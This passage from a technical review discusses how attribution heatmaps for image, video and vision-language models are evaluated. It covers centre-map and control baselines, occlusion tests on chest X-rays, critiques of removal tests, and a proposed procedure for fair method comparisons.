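| Positive control | The test itself | The test can't detect a good map |

Researchers who predict where people look have long had to account for a bias toward the centre of the image. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) attributes this bias to photographers and to the way people view images in a laboratory, and notes a disagreement over whether to handle it in the dataset, the model or the score. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) describes shuffled AUC, a score that takes its negative examples from the positions people looked at in other images. Because the positive and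 negative examples both cluster near the centre, a map that highlights only the centre gains little.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) included a centre map when they tested attribution methods on video classifiers. The table gives results for 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects. IoU compares the boxes with the top quarter of each map.

| Map | Pointing game | IoU | Relevance mass |
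|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 70% | 32% | – |
| Random | 44% | 19% | 49% |
| Layer-CAM | 66% | 29% | 68% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 24% | 64% |
| MambaLRP | 90% | 35% | 81% |
| READ | 81% | 33% | 86% |

The centre map beats Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, on both scores, and matches or beats Integrated Gradients. All four methods would have looked successful if compared only with random maps. READ's IoU is only one point above the centre map's, although its relevance mass is much better than chance.

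The centre is not always the right baseline. In another dataset, Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether each map's most important frame fell within the annotated step of a procedure. The centre control succeeded in 7% of clips, while random maps succeeded in about half. Three of the methods also favoured the first frame, so a control for time would have to test for that bias too.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared each method's maps before and after randomising the model's weights. All four methods passed this test, with correlations of at most 0.06. Integrated Gradients had the lowest correlation but also the lowest IoU, which shows that a map can depend on the trained model and still be poor at finding the annotated object.

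*AnswerMap* (2026) tests its maps for vision-language models against blank and swapped images. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains a given object. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. *AnswerMap* then asks the model to point at the object and computes the probability that the map ranks the cell the model chose above a random one. On one dataset of object descriptions, this probability was 82% for the real image, 50% for a blank image and 48% for another example's image. Attention scored 38%, worse than a random map, even in the layer that *AnswerMap* chose as best.

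### Attention Without Grounding

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combined control regions with a causal test on chest X-rays. They studied the original MedGemma-4B and two versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions more consistently. Fine-tuning changed only layers 15–19 in one version ("targeted") and all 34 layers in the other ("full"). They also studied two X-ray specialists, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent-2-3b, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as positive controls with Grad-CAM maps.

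The first test used 637 PadChest cases with radiologists' boxes. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged MedGemma's attention from the last text token to the 256 image tokens over layers 10–20, kept the top tenth, and measured how much of it covered the true box and three kinds of control box. Coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far away. The 95% interval for the true box is 0.031 to 0.044, so the difference from the shifted box could be noise, but there is no sign that attention covers the finding better than the controls. The fine-tuned versions and other groups of layers gave the same pattern. If coverage here means recall, a random tenth of the tokens would score 0.10, so attention must concentrate where neither the true boxes nor the controls usually lie.

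The second test used 643 CheXlocalize cases with radiologists' pixel masks for ten kinds of finding. No method put more than 22% of its relevance mass inside the masks for any of the vision-language models. The table gives some results, with the lead over a shuffled control in brackets.

| Model and map | Pointing game | Relevance mass | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (targeted), attention | 21.0% (+12.0) | 18.9% | 26.4% (+10.7) |
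| MedGemma (targeted), gradient-weighted attention | 39.7% (+17.1) | 17.6% | 27.9% (+10.3) |
| MedGemma (all versions), Attention Rollout | 0.3% (+0.2) | 7.3% | 6.8% (about 0) |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 37.5% (+12.5) | 20.9% | 30.6% (+7.4) |

Both classifiers beat the shuffled control on every score, so the test can detect maps that follow the findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the failure is specific to the vision-language models' heatmaps, but the table only partly supports this. DenseNet121 also puts less than 22% of its mass inside the masks, and MedGemma's gradient-weighted attention beats the shuffled control by a larger margin on two scores. Attention Rollout clearly fails, as does attention in LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL, which hit the mask in at most 0.2% of cases.

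The third test measures which parts of the X-ray affect the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered one patch at a time with grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell, which takes 256 runs per image on a 16 by 16 grid. They then compared the resulting causal map with attention using rank correlation.

| Model | Correlation of attention with causal map | Causal effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
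|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, targeted | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, full | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

For MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes contain a larger share of the causal effect than of the attention. For Qwen3-VL, they contain a larger share of the attention. Its attention would get the best region score in the table, although the boxes have little effect on its answers. Little can be concluded from LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any causal effect.

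Other attribution methods did no better. Attention Rollout, gradient-weighted attention and Integrated Gradients had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 with the absolute size of the effects in MedGemma, and RISE was close to zero. But on 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the correlations for attention were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The evidence supports the claim that attention is a poor guide to which parts of the image affect the model's output, but not the stronger claim that attention is consistently lower where the effects are larger.

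Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the coarse occlusion grid can partly hide findings smaller than a patch. They also had to use an 8 by 8 grid for Qwen3-VL, with squares four times as large. Occlusion can also miss large findings. If an enlarged heart spans dozens of patches, covering one may change nothing because the rest still show it. *AnswerMap* makes this objection to occlusion in general, so its own method shows each strip alone. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a correlation with a causal map for the classifiers, so this test also lacks the positive control that the second one has.

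One test of CheXagent covered the whole annotated box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect. On PadChest, the difference was close to zero. The same model can therefore rely on the annotated region in one dataset without detectably relying on it in another.

### Box geometry in CREG

Some questions concern a relation between two objects, such as "Where is the cup relative to the bottle?" A map that highlights the cup overlaps with the right box, but this doesn't show that the model used the relation. Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, convert maps from different methods to a shared directional scale to examine this. They divide the image into eight sectors around the centre of the reference object, here the bottle, and compute each sector's share of the attribution:

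$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_k} r_i\, e^{-\rho_i^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i} r_i\, e^{-\rho_i^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of token *i*, $\rho_i$ is its distance from the reference object, $S_k$ is the set of tokens in sector *k*, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The direction error is the angle between the middle of the highest-scoring sector and the line from the reference object to the target. If the cup is directly to the left and the highest-scoring sector is up and to the left, the error is 45 degrees. Random maps have an average error of about 90 degrees.

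The most important control is a map that gives every token in the target's box the same score and every other token zero. The table gives average errors on three datasets for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Map | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target box only | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.1° | 49.4° | 49.2° |
| RISE | 62.0° | 56.9° | 47.1° |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1° | 53.5° | 54.8° |
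| Attention Rollout | 74.8° | 76.1° | 72.0° |
| Random | 89.9° | 94.2° | 91.4° |

The box map's direction error is 28.4 to 34.4 degrees lower than that of the best attribution method, even though the box map doesn't use the model. Tan and colleagues warn that it isn't a neutral baseline, because the score measures the direction to the target and the box supplies the target's position. A model that reasons perfectly about the relation could have a map that spreads over both objects and the background. The comparison still shows that a low direction error isn't evidence of relational reasoning, since locating the target is enough to achieve one.

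Further checks suggest that the maps carry little information about the spatial relation. When Tan and colleagues kept the image fixed and computed maps for "left", "right", "above" and "below", the peak matched the chosen direction 24.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Measuring directions from a random point instead of the reference object reduced the error on COCO-Pairs from 58.1 to 54.0 degrees. They note that a map concentrated on the target could also produce the lower error.

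A positive control shows that the scale can detect a direction when there is one. Tan and colleagues mixed an artificial map centred on the target with a wedge pointing 90 degrees away from it. When the wedge had half the weight, the peak shifted toward the wedge in 88% of cases.

### The objection that region tests reward plausible maps

Region scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) argues that these scores can reward a method for detecting conspicuous objects. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore reports both region scores and removal scores and treats them as complementary.

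Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that localization can improve without faithfulness improving. They trained a brain-tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewarded it when the Grad-CAM map of a transformed scan matched the original scan's map after the same transformation. The maps moved towards the tumours, even though the training used no tumour masks.

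| Score | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Restoration (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Removal (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both region scores improved, while the three perturbation scores moved in different directions. The perturbation changes are within the variation between test groups, so they don't show that faithfulness got worse, but they do mean that the region scores alone can't establish an improvement. Earlier work had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

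A region test becomes informative once researchers have verified the region's causal role, as Xiong and colleagues do with their filter for chest X-rays. A map that misses a verified region has missed something the model's output depended on.

Han and Kim show how much this check can matter. They filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image and compared the change in the prediction with the change from filling a control region of equal area. Filling the ventricle had six times the effect of the control in a convolutional network and twice the effect in a video transformer. The maps' overlap with the ventricle differed much less, at 4.20 times chance for the convolutional network and 3.55 times chance for the transformer.

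Overlap needn't be proportional to causal effect, so the results for individual cases are more informative. In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the area the map selected had a clear effect on the prediction, yet the maps for those cases still overlapped with the ventricle at 3.39 times the chance level. Overlap was also no better than chance at identifying the cases in which the transformer depended more on the ventricle (an AUC of 0.52). It was somewhat useful for the convolutional network (an AUC of 0.67).

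However, the result of a causal test depends on how the test is designed. When Han and Kim filled the ventricle only in the two frames that experts had outlined, the effect was no larger than for the control region, because the transformer could recover the information from the other 30 frames. They also point out that a model could infer the ventricle's shape from the surrounding muscle, in which case their test would wrongly suggest that the ventricle didn't matter.

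### The critique of removal tests

Removal tests need no annotation, but they rely on the assumption that the model's confidence falls quickly when the parts of the input that a good map ranks highest are removed. Ky and colleagues test this assumption by treating the human box as an "oracle explainer", the map that an ideal method would produce. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", removing the boxed racket hardly changes the model's confidence, so the removal test gives the oracle a very poor score.

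Their explanation is that the model can often answer from the text. In the extreme case, confidence stays at 100% whatever the evaluator removes from the image. Every map, even a random one, then has an area of 1 under the removal curve, which is the worst possible result, and an area of 1 under the restoration curve, which is the best possible result.

A weakness of the oracle argument is that it assumes the box is the right explanation. If the model answered from the text alone, the box is merely plausible, and the removal test correctly rejects it. The test fails only if the model used both the racket and the text, and either alone would have been enough. Removing parts of the image but not the text can't distinguish these two situations.

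Ky and colleagues propose a score that also removes text. At each step it computes

$$\text{Interaction} = f_{\text{both}} - f_{\text{image}} - f_{\text{text}} + f_{\text{none}}$$

where each *f* is the model's confidence after the evaluator removes the top-ranked parts of both inputs, of the image, of the text, or of neither. They average this over many steps and combine it with a matching calculation for restoration. The table works through three simple cases for a map that correctly identifies the evidence in both inputs.

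| What the answer needs | None removed | Image removed | Text removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Text only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The interaction separates the last two cases, which removal from the image alone can't do. But it gives a correct map the lowest value when either input is enough, the same situation where the ordinary test was unfair to the oracle. It measures something narrower than faithfulness, namely whether a map highlights evidence that works only in combination. Ky and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using datasets designed to limit answers from text alone.

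They also found that attribution methods ranked by removing parts of the image came out in almost unrelated order when ranked by removing parts of the text (a rank correlation of −0.06). They call this an "evaluation collapse". This result is weaker evidence than the tennis racket example, since a method can be good at scoring image patches and bad at scoring words.

Attention Rollout performs very differently in the two kinds of test. It was among the worst methods on the X-ray masks and in CREG, but its interaction score of 0.101 was just below AttnLRP's 0.102, the highest that Ky and colleagues measured. Random maps scored 0.073, and TAM, which was designed to locate the objects that a model names, scored only 0.081. The models and questions differed between these studies, so the tests might disagree less on the same data. Yuan and colleagues' joint test for VTRACE limits how much the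 question can make up for the missing image.

Removal tests need controls as much as region tests do. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, replacing the removed pixels with an average colour instead of a blur changed the ranking of the methods. Trędowicz and colleagues scored each map by subtracting the area under the removal curve from the area under the restoration curve. On one dataset, their centre map scored 0.10, compared with −0.03 for random maps and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. The centre map doesn't depend on the video, but it got about half the score of Integrated Gradients because objects near the middle of the frame also affect the model's output.

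*AnswerMap* controls for the amount of image deleted by also deleting random regions with the same number of cells. On questions about text in photographs, deleting the top eighth of cells in its map changed 53% of the model's correct answers, compared with 19% for attention and 8% for a random region. Attention therefore contained some information about what the model needed, even though attention maps ranked the place the model pointed to lower than chance would.

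## What a fair comparison holds equal

*AnswerMap* holds one condition equal by deleting the same number of cells for every map. Many other conditions can differ between two attribution methods, and any of them can make the scores differ. The purpose of the comparison determines which differences an evaluator should remove.

### Explanations of a model and finished tools

To compare how well attribution methods account for a model's computation, an evaluator should apply them all to the same computation and remove every difference except how they assign scores. If the goal is instead to find the best finished tool, for example for highlighting the source of an answer in a scanned contract, the evaluator should not convert the outputs to a coarser grid, because each tool's native resolution is part of what the user gets.

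*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) compares two ways of citing evidence in documents. In one, the model writes the coordinates of a box. In the other, it quotes the evidence, and software matches the quote to one of the blocks that a parser has outlined on the page. The table gives recall for Qwen3-VL-8B as the required overlap increases.

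| Required overlap | Coordinates | Quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct page only | 30.7% | – |
| IoU of at least 10% | 5.8% | 42.3% |
| IoU of at least 70% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

A correctly matched quote fits the evidence closely because the parser supplies the outline. This helps someone reading the document, but it is weak evidence that quotes better reflect the model's computation. The outline doesn't explain the whole gap, because in a control for granularity, recall stopped falling as the required overlap rose but still stayed between 5.0% and 23.5% across models.

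In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the journal version of their study of thresholds, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored attribution methods as tools for finding objects. They blurred the gradient maps heavily, because blurring had helped on held-out images. On the OpenImages dataset, average precision over three networks was 60.5% for CAM, 57.5% for Integrated Gradients and 54.8% for the plain gradient. CAM was therefore best at finding these objects, but this doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful.

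### The conditions that have to match

A comparison of methods as explanations should hold eight things equal.

| Condition | What a difference can do |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models rely more on the annotated region, which raises the score of any faithful method |
| Preprocessing | A crop or a change of resolution alters which pixels each token covers |
| Output text | A single word and a full answer can have different relevant regions |
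| Network depth | A method that explains only the last layers has an easier task |
| Scoring grid | Recall in patches can rank methods differently from recall in pixels |
| Budget | A method that selects more of the image tends to gain recall |
| Tuning data | Extra labelled images let a method fit its settings to the annotations |
| Post-processing | Blurring or drawing boxes changes the size and shape of the selection |

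The output text can easily vary if the model writes a new answer for each method. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) prevents this with teacher forcing, feeding the model a fixed text and recording the score it gives each word in turn. Every method then explains the same words, using the same audio and video positions. For answers with step-by-step reasoning, Xiong and colleagues had every method explain the probability of the whole generated sequence.

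A shared scoring grid can still favour one side. *PhaseWin* (2026) presents a search method that ranks image regions, and converts its competitors' pixel maps into scores for the same regions. vStream's developers do much the same with their own segments. Both methods therefore work in their native units, while their competitors' output has to be converted. A grid that suits no particular method would be more neutral.

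A threshold rule shared by every method can also suit some maps better than others, as the results with fixed and tuned thresholds showed. Liang and colleagues compared ERCR with 13 other methods on one model, using the same prompts, threshold rules and matching of words to masks. The threshold rules came from the evaluation of TAM, one of the 13.

A fair comparison should hold computation equal as well as the budget, because a method could otherwise look better simply by trying more combinations of regions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts every run of the model that a search method needs, including the runs that choose its starting point.

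### Equal depth

The argument for comparing methods at the same depth comes from research on image classifiers. Rao, Böhle and Schiele made it in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, their 2022 study of mosaics made from several images. They write a network as two parts:

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

The method explains *g* and treats *h* as preprocessing. Integrated Gradients normally starts from the pixels, so *h* does nothing and *g* is the whole network. Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so *h* contains all the convolutional layers and *g* only the short final step that turns their output into class scores. Grad-CAM's task is easier because the earlier layers have already done most of the processing needed to recognise the object.

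Rao, Böhle and Schiele therefore ran every method on the image itself, on a middle layer and on the last convolutional layer. They used mosaics of four images, each of which the network could classify with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method for each of three tests:

- **GridPG** is the mosaic test described earlier, in which every cell can affect every class score.
- **DiFull** passes each cell through the network separately and gives it its own classification step. The other cells can't affect the score, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong.
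- **DiPart** also gives each cell its own classification step, but lets some information leak across the borders.

On GridPG, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, both did poorly at the pixel level. Their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, both methods located the cell about as well as Grad-CAM, which did very poorly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's usual lead therefore comes from being applied at a late layer rather than from how it computes scores.

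The methods still differed when compared at equal depth. In DiFull, the top left and bottom right cells showed the same class, and only one of them could affect the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole mosaic. The input-gradient methods were almost perfect at every depth, since the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero. DiFull doesn't measure how a method distributes its scores within the correct cell, so a good result is necessary but not sufficient to show that the method's attributions are correct.

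Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in seven convolutional networks. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM was poor except near that layer. Relevance propagation (LRP) did well at every depth, but only with suitable settings. One setting, γ, controls how much extra weight LRP gives to positive contributions. With γ at 0.01 or below, LRP located the cells poorly, particularly at the pixel level, but it worked well with the commonly used value of 0.25.

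Post-processing can affect scores as much as depth does. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* reports that pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps outscored Grad-CAM at the last layer once they were blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same mosaics, and the rank correlation between their scores on the VGG11 network rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The mosaics were 448 pixels wide, so the filter was wider than a cell. Blurring on that scale can help a map point to the correct quarter of an image, but it would be far too coarse for a small object.

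According to Rao and colleagues, maps from the last layer locate objects well but explain little of the network, while maps from the pixels explain all of it but are noisy. Someone choosing a finished tool may reasonably prefer the last layer, but a comparison of explanations should run all the methods at the same depth, and ideally at several depths.

They leave vision transformers to future work, so applying their argument to multimodal models is an extrapolation. In a model like PaliGemma, a method that scores visual tokens explains only the language model, while a method that scores pixels also has to explain the vision encoder. The visual tokens that enter the language model are a sensible common starting point. Perturbation methods can start there too if the evaluator replaces visual tokens instead of blacking out pixels.

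### Equal tuning

Choe and colleagues argue for equal tuning. The methods they study train only on image labels, but developers can still use boxes or masks to choose the settings. One earlier paper picked its threshold after looking at a few results, and others chose settings on the test images.

The protocol gives every method the same held-out images and 30 random combinations of settings. It samples the settings from the full range of workable values so that a method doesn't benefit from the researchers' experience with it. The choice of settings can matter a great deal. On photographs of birds, 66% of the random combinations did worse than a map that simply highlights the centre.

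All the methods also get the same amount of training, which puts those that need more at a disadvantage. One method had a reported accuracy of 52.4% on the bird photographs but reached only 39.2% under the shared schedule, which Choe and colleagues attribute to the shorter training. Giving each method 30 trials isn't perfectly neutral either, because some have more settings to search. CAM has two, while Hide-and-Seek, which hides random squares of the training images, has four, so the trials explore its options less thoroughly.

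The journal version scores each method at the end of training instead of at its best point, since early peaks are mostly noise. With this change and revised scores, none of the later methods with results on all three datasets beat CAM on average.

For attribution methods, the same principle covers the choice of layer, attention head, starting image, blur and threshold. The best-threshold rule of Bousselham and colleagues treats methods equally in this sense, but it tunes on the test images. If there are no labelled images to spare for tuning, automatically generated boxes may be a substitute. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reports that settings chosen with such boxes performed about as well as settings chosen with human-drawn boxes.

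### The many procedures called Grad-CAM

Two studies can also use the same name for different methods. In an audit of 175 papers, Wall and colleagues found 13 distinct procedures among the 26 papers that justified or cited an adaptation of Grad-CAM to transformers. Another 101 papers cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, so it is unclear what they computed.

The procedures can also differ in the order of their steps, which can change how patches rank. Suppose one attention head contributes 3 to patch P and 2 to patch Q, while another contributes −2 to P and 0 to Q. If a procedure adds up the heads and then sets negative totals to zero, P scores 1 and Q scores 2. If it sets negative contributions to zero before adding, P scores 3 and Q scores 2, which reverses the ranking.

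In vision-language models, which 54 of the papers study, a Grad-CAM map can come from the vision encoder alone or from the attention between words and patches. Wall and colleagues show an example with the BLIP model in which the map changes considerably with the chosen word and layer.

A new method that beats "Grad-CAM" has beaten only one version of it. Xiong et al. and Bousselham et al. both use Grad-CAM as a baseline, but they may not have run the same procedure, so their results may not be comparable. Wall et al. ask researchers to report the layer, the internal vectors, the output the gradients start from, how they treat tokens that don't represent patches, and how they combine heads. A researcher could also run several versions and report the range of scores.

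The audit also shows that the last layer can't serve as the common depth for transformers. In a standard vision transformer, only the classification token passes from the last layer to the classifier, so the patches' gradients vanish there and some last-layer maps are nearly blank. Similarly, a language model computes the next token's logit from the vector at the latest position, so the last layer's output at the image positions has no effect on that logit.

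### A procedure for comparing methods

A researcher who wants to compare attribution methods as explanations could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model, the preprocessing and the words to explain. Run all the methods at the same depth, and tune them on the same held-out images.
2. Save every map in its native units, along with the pixels that each unit covers.
3. Pool all the maps to the coarsest grid that any of the methods uses. Add up the positive scores in each cell, and divide the score of a unit that crosses a boundary in proportion to its area. Use area weighting for the annotated region.
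4. Score the same maps at the pixel level, giving every pixel in a unit an equal share of its score.
5. Compute recall and precision for a range of budgets, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the image's area.
6. Report the results separately for small, medium and large objects, with size limits chosen in advance.
7. Compute paired bootstrap intervals for the differences between methods.
8. Rank the methods by recall on the shared grid and at the pixel level, and report the rank correlation between the two rankings.

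Control regions and control maps should go through the same steps.

Area weighting in step 3 avoids the reversals in the earlier two-method example. It also makes the scores from steps 3 and 4 easy to interpret. If the budget is a whole number of cells, the method with the coarsest grid gets the same recall in both steps, so any change in its rank comes from the finer methods, whose maps lose detail and noise when the evaluator pools them.

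Stating budgets as shares of the image's area prevents methods with larger units from selecting more of the image. A comparison needs a range of budgets because a small budget limits the recall possible on large objects, while a large one may let nearly every method cover small objects.

Some methods return one selection instead of a ranking. TRACE, by Gu and colleagues, searches directly for the best set of a fixed number of regions. The best set of ten needn't contain the best set of five, so an evaluator has to run the search again for each set size. MedFocus returns a single box or the whole image, so the fairest comparison has the other methods select the same amount of area.

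A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular images in the test. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference between the two methods' scores. After 1,000 such samples, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The samples are paired, meaning both methods are scored on the same images. Suppose one method has recalls of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% on four images and another has 85%, 65%, 25% and 5%. Separate intervals for the two methods would overlap widely because the images vary in difficulty, but the paired difference is five points in every sample.

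Earlier work has used most of these steps. *PhaseWin* and vStream's developers pool maps into shared regions. Sadanandan and Behzadan enlarge maps to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring them against masks. Choe and colleagues compute pixel precision and recall at every threshold. Liu and colleagues split their results by object size. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* uses 1,000 bootstrap samples and keeps all the words from a clip together, because results from the same clip aren't independent. Results for several objects in one image aren't independent either.

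The combination of these steps is a recommendation, not an established protocol. The same is true of using area to set budgets across different units, scoring the same maps at two granularities, and computing the rank correlation between them. The closest precedent for the correlation is a test by Choe and colleagues of whether the ranking of settings on the tuning images carried over to the test images. It largely did, with Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, between 0.87 and 1.

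### A small rank correlation

Suppose five methods have the following recalls at a budget of 20%. Method X has the coarsest grid, so its recall doesn't change.

| Method | Pixel recall | Pixel rank | Shared-grid recall | Shared-grid rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 62% | 1 | 52% | 3 | 4 |
| W | 58% | 2 | 66% | 1 | 1 |
| X | 55% | 3 | 55% | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 47% | 4 | 41% | 5 | 1 |
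| Z | 40% | 5 | 48% | 4 | 1 |

For *n* methods without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. The lowest possible value is −1, for two rankings in exactly opposite order.

With only five methods, a correlation of 0.6 between the two rankings is weak evidence that they agree. If one ranking were a random shuffle of the other, the correlation would be at least this high 17.5% of the time. A high correlation can also hide a change in which method comes first, which matters most. If the top two methods swapped places and the others stayed put, the correlation would still be 0.9. The researcher should therefore publish both rankings alongside the correlation.

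Ranks also don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. Two methods that differ by 0.1 points can swap places by chance, and that lowers the correlation as much as a swap between two methods that differ by 20 points. Recomputing the correlation in each bootstrap sample shows how much of the disagreement could come from such near-ties.

### Where a shared grid hurts fine-grained methods

Pooling to a coarse grid can hide a fine-grained method's main strength. Suppose a 7 by 7 pixel object sits in the top left corner of a 14 by 14 pixel patch. One pixel-level method gives its highest scores to exactly those 49 pixels, and another gives its highest scores to the 49 pixels in the opposite corner of the patch. A token-level method ranks the patch first.

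| Method | Pixel recall, budget of 49 pixels | Shared-grid recall, budget of one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level, correct corner | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel-level, wrong corner | 0% | 100% |
| Token-level | 25% on average | 100% |

The token-level method gives all 196 pixels the same score, so the evaluator has to choose 49 of them at random. On the shared grid, all three methods select the same patch, so a method that finds the object scores the same as one that misses it. This problem is worst for small objects and for models that merge patches into large tokens.

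A shared grid can also help a fine-grained method. If a pixel-level map contains scattered noise, its highest-scoring pixels may lie in the background even though the object has the largest total score. Pooling then ranks the object highest, much as blurring improved Integrated Gradients on the mosaics. A fine-grained method that ranks higher on the shared grid than at the pixel level probably has this kind of noise.

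Pooling to the coarsest shared units works poorly when one method scores whole objects. If that method divides the image into a car, a person and the background, pooling every map to those three segments would erase nearly all the detail in the other maps. It is better to spread each segment's score evenly over its pixels and use the coarsest regular grid among the remaining methods. The segment-based method still benefits from its outlines, so the evaluator should also score the other methods after pooling their maps into the same segments.
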